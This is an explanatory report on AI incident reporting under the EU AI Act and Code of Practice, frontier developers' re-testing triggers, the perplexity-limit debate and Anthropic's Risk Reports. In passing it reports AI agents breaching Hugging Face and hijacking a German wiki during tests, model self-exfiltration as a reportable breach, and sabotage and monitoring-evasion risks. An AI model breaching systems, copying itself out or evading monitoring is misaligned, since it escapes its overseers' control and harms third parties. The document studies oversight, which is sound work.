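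A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, though some incidents have shorter deadlines. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours.

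Under the Omnibus, reports about systems the AI Office now supervises go to the Office instead. For example, a recruitment tool that is part of LinkedIn, a very large online platform, would probably fall under the AI Office, while a small vendor's tool would fall under a national authority. The AI Office forwards the information to the authority in the provider's home country, which may not be where the harm happened. Since national authorities also notify the Commission of every serious incident, the Commission should end up with all the reports.

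A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" must be reported within two days. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, and the draft's examples of such interests include public health and "the functioning of democratic institutions". This is the closest Article 73 comes to covering harm to society. But it applies only to breaches of the law, so it would not cover harm that arises when many companies each lawfully decide to rely more on AI. One of the definition's two versions also requires the same operator to have committed the breach in at least three countries.

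### The parallel duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so the details for models come from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

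Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a company monitors a released model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and the tools and access it has. The Code suggests eleven methods, such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, searching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A company that builds products on its own model must also monitor the model in those products. Unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

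Commitment 9 covers incident reports. Its deadlines largely match those of Article 73, but it adds one for cyberattacks. All the deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement.

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
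| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that. The first report gives the start and end dates, the victims and the chain of events. Later reports add the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, including near misses. This format suits a cyberattack better than a slow change in people's habits, which has no clear start date and may have no identifiable victim.

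A company can have to reassess its model because of monitoring results or an incident. Measure 7.6 requires it to update its Model Report, the safety file it gives the AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One listed ground is a material change in how the model is used or integrated into AI systems. So a company could, in principle, have to reassess a model that works exactly as before because people have started to rely on it for different things. But the company itself judges whether the change undermines its safety case, and it does so only for its own model.

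### What companies have reported so far

Mandatory incident reporting for AI is new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required it for general-purpose systems as of July 2025. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has no track record to assess, and the public evidence on Article 55 consists of a few cases from 2026.

The best-known incident is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had carried it out during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the paper that recounts the episode, treats it as evidence that developers need stronger duties to share information.

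OpenAI also reported the hijacking of the German wiki to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required this report but may not require one for the next incident. The doubt arises because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, and OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to the unreleased model. The Code is broader because its signatories promise to track and report incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. But it is voluntary, so a company that has not signed it could still rely on the narrower reading of Article 55.

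The Next Web's article is mainly about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI also filed a report on this one, but outside researchers had found the problem after both the company's monitoring and the AI Office missed it. The two cases show that a developer can miss conspicuous behaviour by its own agents, which should lower expectations that monitoring will catch subtler changes. But two cases are too few to establish how often monitoring works, especially since the problems it catches early are less likely to become news.

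The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

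National authorities are less ready. When FPF compiled its timeline in summer 2026, a year after the deadline for designating authorities, only five of the 27 member states had notified a final contact point for the Act, and another three had notified a provisional one. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the rest more time to do so.

### A hiring system that gets worse

To see how the duties fit together, suppose a company starts selling a hiring system in January 2028, when the high-risk duties already apply. The system sorts applications into "interview" and "reject". Its documentation gives an error rate of 8 per cent, meaning that experienced recruiters who reread the applications disagree with 8 per cent of its decisions. Then new qualifications appear, and applicants learn to write for the software. The error rate rises by one percentage point each quarter, reaching 12 per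 cent after a year.

Employers are unlikely to notice a rise in the error rate, because they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. The provider therefore has to arrange for someone to reread a random sample that includes rejected applications. Suppose experienced recruiters reread 1,000 each quarter. If the true error rate were still 8 per cent, about 19 samples in 20 would show a rate between 6.3 and 9.7 per cent (8 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000)). A result of 9 per cent after the first quarter would therefore prove little. A result of 10 per cent after the second would be a warning, and 12 per cent after a year would leave little doubt that the error rate had risen.

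The provider will see this drift only if it compares each result with the original 8 per cent. Chance alone can easily produce a two-point difference between two samples of this size, so a provider that compared each quarter only with the one before could miss the drift for years. The Act helps here because the documentation contains a figure from before the sale. But this baseline can change, because the provider can state a new figure when it releases a new version.

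Once the provider has found the drift, it has to evaluate the risk again under Article 9. It must also inform the employers that use the system, and correct the system or, if it cannot, take it out of use. Finding the cause may be difficult, because employers need to keep their logs for only six months and could have deleted the logs from before the drift began.

The provider may also have to report the errors, depending on who is affected. If they mostly affect women or an ethnic minority, the system is probably causing unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's examples of reportable breaches include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The provider would have 15 days to report the breach, or two days if it was also a widespread infringement. The authority would then inform the public body that enforces equality law.

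If the errors affect everyone equally, there may be nothing to report. The system would get 400 more of every 10,000 applications wrong than it did at the start, but an employer does not usually break the law by choosing badly among applicants. The provider would still have to repair the system, but the authorities might never hear about the errors.

### The same system when recruiters stop reading

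Now suppose the error rate stays at 8 per cent, but the recruiters change their habits. At first they read every application and correct three-quarters of the system's mistakes. After two years without obvious trouble, they read only one application in ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they never overrule a correct decision.

| Per 10,000 applications | Recruiters read every file | Recruiters read one file in ten |
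|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 800 | 800 |
| Mistakes that recruiters correct | 600 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions that reach applicants | 200 | 740 |

The provider's quarterly sample would give the same result as before, because it measures the software, which has not changed. Yet almost four times as many applicants would get a wrong decision. If the provider saved money by counting the recruiters' corrections instead of paying experts to reread applications, the result would be even more misleading, because the apparent error rate would fall from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

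If the error rate stays constant while corrections fall sharply, people have most likely stopped checking. Logs showing that recruiters keep each file open for less time would be further evidence. The provider may already have most of these data, so whether anyone is required to examine them matters more than any technical obstacle.

The provider arguably has to track how often recruiters correct the system. Its monitoring must show continued compliance with the Act's requirements, including Article 14, which requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Correction rates are obvious evidence of whether the design achieves this, and the Commission could recommend them in its 2027 template. The counterargument is that Article 14 governs how the provider builds the system, while Article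 26 covers the employer's staffing. An employer could point to a trained recruiter with the authority to overrule the system, since Article 26 sets no minimum number of files that the recruiter must read. An authority might reply that a recruiter who reads almost no files is not overseeing the system, but it would first have to find out how many the recruiter reads.

Incident reporting would add little. The system has not malfunctioned, and the extra mistakes may not break any law. Even if the mistakes led to discrimination, the employer and the provider could disagree about who was at fault. The Commission's draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. It is arguably foreseeable that users will leave files unread, since the Act warns of automation bias, but the draft does not address this.

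The recruiters' change of habit is also not necessarily bad. Real recruiters have biases and sometimes overrule correct decisions, so if the system is accurate enough, applicants might do better when recruiters intervene less. Correction rates can show that people have handed over a decision, but someone still has to judge whether they should have. Judging this for a whole labour market would take figures from every provider, and the Act does not require anyone to collect and combine them.

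## Re-testing models at fixed intervals or compute increments

The companies' frontier safety frameworks also provide for testing a model before anyone outside the company uses it. In their first frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a factor by which training compute could grow before the next test, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a time limit. All three later withdrew these numbers.

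### Why developers chose compute and time

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Pretraining results improve fairly predictably as developers add compute, so it is sensible to test again after a large increase in compute.

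Improvements after pretraining are harder to track. A developer can improve an existing model without pretraining a new one, and users keep finding better ways to prompt it or connect it to other software. Developers had no good measure of these gains, so they scheduled re-tests at fixed time intervals.

A model can become dangerous between periodic tests, so developers wanted a buffer. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). It also wanted a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should show the danger when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the dangerous level.

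The worst case is a model that narrowly avoids triggering the alarm at one test. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown by almost a factor of four, which takes it to about two-thirds of the dangerous level (4/6). Post-training gains use up some of the remaining margin. Anthropic later estimated informally that these gains were worth about a factor of three per year, or 1.3 in three months. The combined increase is a factor of about 5.3, just within the sixfold buffer.

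This calculation assumes that a dangerous ability appears at a predictable amount of effective compute. If an ability appears suddenly, or if testers fail to elicit an ability the model already has, the buffer may offer no protection.

### How developers estimate effective compute

Suppose a company finds a training method that needs only half as much compute for the same result. If it switches to the new method and keeps its compute constant, its next model will perform like one trained the old way with twice the compute, so its effective compute has doubled.

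Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the measure more exactly. Effective compute has increased by a factor of K if a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have if the company had multiplied the baseline model's training compute by K. A company could estimate K in four steps:

1. Train several models by the baseline method, each with a different amount of compute, and record their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen.
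2. Fit a curve that relates loss to compute.
3. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
4. Use the curve to find how much compute the baseline method would have needed for that loss, and divide the answer by the baseline model's compute.

If loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, quadrupling compute would lower loss by 6.7 per cent (1 − 4^−0.05 ≈ 0.067). A new model with a loss 6.7 per cent below the baseline model's would therefore have four times the baseline's effective compute, however much compute the company used.

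The curve is so flat that a small error in measuring the fall has a large effect on the calculated increase. If the company measured a fall of 5.7 per cent, it would calculate an increase of only 3.2 times and might not run the full tests. If it measured 7.7 per cent, it would calculate an increase of 5.0 times.

The result also depends on which text is used. A model may have improved a lot at programming but very little at biology, so a single number can overstate progress relevant to one danger and understate it for another. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data on subjects relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but called this an open research question and warned that the company might replace the measure entirely. Companies rarely publish the loss figures behind an estimate, so outsiders have little chance of checking it.

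Raw compute is easier to verify but is a poorer guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were each trained with less than 10^26 operations, many with far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, these included models that had advanced the frontier. A rule that required re-testing only after raw compute quadrupled could have missed much of this progress.

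### What the three companies promised

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, had the smallest increment. The company would test as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

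| Company | First numbers | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4x effective compute, and every three months (2023) | 4x, or six months of post-training improvements (2024) |
| OpenAI | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | New or changed deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests of the most powerful models (2025) |

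None of the three companies published an argument for its factor over the others'. A company with a larger buffer can safely test less often, which could explain the difference between two and six. Judging which company was the most careful would require knowing the size and reliability of each buffer.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended the time limit from three months to six. The company explained that the three-month cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. This is plausible, because testers have to work out how an attacker might use the model, build suitable tasks, and give the model enough tools and practice to show its full ability. A hurried team may well repeat last quarter's tests.

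However, the longer interval meant that a model could improve more between tests than the old sixfold buffer covered. At Anthropic's estimated rate, six months of post-training gains amount to a factor of about 1.7. Multiplied by a fourfold increase in effective compute, that makes 6.9. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. Instead, testers would informally forecast how much a model might improve before the next round.

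The second version also made testing a two-stage process, and Version 2.2 kept this process. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements met this standard. A model that didn't meet it needed no further tests, unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered a comprehensive assessment, which they could do at any time.

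Because Anthropic compared each model with the last fully tested one, a series of 1.5-fold improvements would reach the fourfold trigger at the fourth step (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1). If it had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, such a series would never have reached the trigger. The policy also set a fixed baseline for the danger from biological and similar weapons. Testers compared what an attacker could do with the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023, a comparison Anthropic admitted was difficult in practice.

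Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment within about a month. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, by adding safeguards and checking whether the next threshold was also close. The review therefore had stronger consequences than the Commission's reviews under Article 112. But Anthropic's chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy decided whether the evidence was good enough, and the company could change the policy with its board's approval.

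Anthropic kept the six-month rule until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around periodic Risk Reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already dropped their numeric triggers for re-testing in 2025. OpenAI's newer rule avoids pointless tests of a model that has barely changed, but it requires testing only if the company suspects that a deployment could reach a threshold.

### How often the triggers would fire

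If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a trigger set at a factor of k fires every 12 × ln k / ln g months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of growth in which compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Progress at double that rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

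At ninefold annual growth, compute reaches a fourfold trigger every 7.6 months (12 × ln 4 / ln 9), so a six-month deadline comes first. At 81-fold growth, it reaches the trigger every 3.8 months, before the deadline. The table also includes a middle case of 11.8-fold growth, based on Anthropic's estimate in Version 2.2 that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold.

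| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | Months to 4x (Anthropic) | Months to 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 11.8-fold | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 81-fold | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, it quadruples every six months, so the fourfold trigger and the six-month interval require a test at the same time. Under Anthropic's original three-month interval, growth would have had to exceed 256-fold a year for the compute trigger to come first. Under Google DeepMind's combination of a sixfold trigger and a three-month interval, it would have had to exceed almost 1,300-fold. At any ordinary rate of progress, both companies had therefore promised a test every three months, and the compute trigger would have mattered only in an extraordinary jump. Anthropic's move to six months made its compute trigger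 much more important.

The fourfold trigger matters most if AI begins to speed up AI research. At the 81-fold annual rate, effective compute could grow ninefold between tests if the company relied only on a six-month clock. With the fourfold trigger, the company would test in time, but it would have to do so every 3.8 months. An assessment that takes a month would occupy more than a quarter of each cycle, and effective compute would grow by another 44 per cent during the assessment.

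In practice, growth is less smooth than the formula implies. A company may pretrain one large model and then build on it for a year, so its effective compute stays level and then jumps. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this by requiring a test after each fourfold increase, even during a training run.

### Trigger points in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice includes the same idea without the numbers. Under Measure 1.2, a company that has signed the Code runs lighter tests at suitable "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The Code names six ways to define one, which a company might apply as follows:

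- **Time:** test every three months.
- **Training compute:** test after each doubling.
- **Development stage:** test at the end of pretraining, and again before employees start using the model.
- **User access:** test before opening the model to the public after a trial with a few customers.
- **Inference compute:** test when the model gets much more computing time to work on each answer.
- **Affordances:** test when the model gets new tools or permissions, such as control of a web browser.

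This list suits current models better than effective compute alone. Without any change in its training, a model can solve harder problems if it has more time to reason, and can do more damage if it can act on the internet. User access also takes some account of the world outside the company, but it covers only who may use the model. That trigger would not be met if existing users came to rely more on an unchanged model.

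The six trigger points are examples. The company chooses its own, along with the values that set them off, and must describe and justify them in its safety framework, which the AI Office can read. The tests can be automatic and need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company must look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment. It must carry out a full risk assessment before release in any case.

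Automatic tests take few enough resources to run often, and they leave experts free for deeper work. This could solve the problem that led Anthropic to lengthen its interval. However, signatories' testing is hard to compare, because one may test after every doubling of compute while another tests only at the end of each development stage, and both can comply.

### Late and incomplete tests

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy is the most detailed public record of how a developer kept to its testing intervals. The results, from October 2024, are still on the page where the company logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update.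 Some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, especially as the testers used the extra time to improve their work. The weak techniques matter more, because they make a model look less capable than it is, and a misleading test done on time can be worse than a late one. The missing buffer also mattered, because it was supposed to make testing at intervals safe. Anthropic relied instead on rough predictions and the observation that abilities were improving smoothly at the time.

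Anthropic responded by doubling the interval, removing the buffer and starting to track gaps in its testing techniques. Each change has a reasonable explanation, but a developer that sets its own deadlines can always extend one it misses. Anthropic did at least publish the shortfalls. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, which would check only whether it had followed its procedures.

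Later evidence suggests that lengthening the interval was risky. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index built from many tests has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024. If so, six months now bring as much change as more than eleven months did before. Anthropic lengthened its interval in October 2024, when the acceleration had already begun but few people could have been sure of it.

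### Tests that no longer separate models

Re-testing is useful only if the tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. For several years, developers could cite their models' failures as evidence that the models were safe. A model that could not complete the easier steps of building a weapon could hardly complete the whole task. Developers lose this evidence when models pass nearly every test they can write.

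Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for AI research. Under Version 2.2, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic supplemented the assessment with a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also described abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

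Anthropic now also tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, as described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method. The index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places models and tests on a common scale. In the theory's simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty.

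When ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time, and a small gain in ability noticeably changes the score. A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 4 units gets about 98.2 per cent of questions right, and one that exceeds it by 6 units gets about 99.8 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, that is roughly two mistakes compared with none, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test can show that both models are strong, but no longer how strong. Combining tests helps as long as some of them are still difficult.

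*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies using safety frameworks justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some upper limit, but an easy test gives only a lower limit. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics. These would be difficult enough, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the problem might be beyond any person or machine. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

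Testing more often cannot fix this. If a model has reached the top of the scale, its results will be the same at every trigger point, and the company will learn no more from testing every three months than from testing once a year.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that does not rely on a limited supply of test questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the same loss that a company can use to estimate effective compute.

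The proposal goes further than a fourfold trigger, which only leads to more tests. Developers would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would hold back the next model at each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI also published log-perplexities for its past models. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The earlier values are useful reference points, but people learned which capabilities came with them only after the models existed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

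Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects reactions from some researchers who welcomed the idea. A METR employee, speaking personally, considered perplexity much better than compute alone because efficiency gains account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for many ways of setting limits.

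The blog supports tracking perplexity but notes that scores are hard to compare across companies, because differences in how they split text into pieces and in their training data change the score. A shared limit of 0.70 might therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparison within one company is easier, though a change in how it splits text can still distort the trend.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

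Most importantly, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1, although their losses were almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scored 149, also at roughly GPT-4o's loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

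OpenAI's history also supports this. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A trigger based only on pretraining loss would hardly have fired in that time, even though OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems. The early frameworks did not rely on such a trigger alone. OpenAI would also test after a major algorithmic breakthrough, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind would test at set intervals. The flat stretch in the data may be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI concedes that it measured the losses on a small amount of text. Kaplan's comparison of individual models supports the same point and depends less on the shape of the curve.

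Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if companies that could no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into other methods.

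Kaplan expects companies to respond to a limit on pretraining by shifting towards reinforcement learning, and considers that stage more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also spend the waiting time on better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

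Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as capable. Effective compute has the same weakness if a company estimates it from loss. Companies had less reason to do this under the old frameworks, though, because those that reached the trigger only had to run more tests.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index of overall ability would cover what loss leaves out, and loss would still show improvement after models had mastered the index's tests. But both measures could stay nearly level while models became more capable if a company made large gains through reinforcement learning after its models had reached the top of the available tests.

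## Periodic review of safety frameworks and company risk reports

Testing a model can show whether it has reached a threshold, but finding out whether the company chose the right threshold or promised adequate safeguards requires a review of the policy itself. For example, Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further tests.

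One risk of policy reviews is that a company can redefine a threshold shortly before a model reaches it, avoiding the consequences even if it tests every model on time.

### Anthropic's reviews since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy as Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and revised it four times between April and July. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, was still the newest version listed when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026.

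Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) implied that the company would stop developing or releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes two reasons the company gave. First, if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have been so burdensome. The new policy relies more on disclosure, through a public list of safety goals and a periodic Risk Report.

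Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released by a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that carries out large-scale research by itself. In the report, the company estimates how much risk remains after safeguards, considers whether any threshold has been crossed, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

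One report covers everything the developer is running rather than a single model, but it is limited to catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or failed to match the previous report. It must reassess whether decisions to start using a model internally between reports still look reasonable given what it has since learned. It must also list changes to its safety goals and any goals it missed. Anthropic can change any goal, but it tries not to make one easier merely because it failed to reach it. In its log of such changes, Anthropic records that early discussions left it sceptical that isolated computer networks, one of its security ideas, would be feasible within one or two years.

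Anthropic must analyse some models before its next report. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model is in this category.

The chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy approve each Risk Report and decide how to act on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

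#### When outsiders must review a report

The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic believes it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases.

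The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They get the report with almost nothing removed, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic still has an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its procedures. A report that appeared on time and covered every required topic would pass this check even if its conclusions were wrong.

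### The first Risk Report

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May, although neither condition for a compulsory review applied.

METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", much as the European Commission counted people who skipped a question as satisfied with the AI Act's lists. A larger problem was that Anthropic's overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI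 could speed up AI research substantially long before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic prepared corrections, and METR accounted for them in a second version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still considered the support for the rating inadequate.

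The outside review therefore improved the reasoning but did not change the result. It also shows that a company can reach a correct rating for weak reasons, and similar reasoning could lead to a wrong rating next time.

### How the research threshold changed

The threshold for automated AI research is the most important one in Anthropic's policy, because reaching it can make outside review mandatory and because faster research could bring on the other dangers sooner. Its definition has changed three times in 2026.

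| Version | Definition of the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Two levels: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and one that can dramatically accelerate progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | One level: a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, clarified to mean the progress of AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers |
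| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in April, but not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, however much AI contributes |

The distinction made in April is real because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily double the rate of progress. They may still have to wait for computers or run out of good ideas. Anthropic announced the April revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the policy's changelog.

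The July text gives two ways to reach the threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the company could observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

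The second comparison matters if progress would otherwise slow down. If the fastest past growth in effective compute was ninefold per year, double that rate would be 81-fold per year.

| Case | Yearly growth without AI's help | Yearly growth with it | Speed-up from AI | Rate compared with the past record | Doubling under the July text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress takes off | 9-fold | 81-fold | 2 times | 2 times | Yes |
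| AI offsets a slowdown | 3-fold | 9-fold | 2 times | The same | No |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 3-fold | 27-fold | 3 times | 1.5 times | No |

In the last case AI triples the rate of progress and the threshold is still not met.

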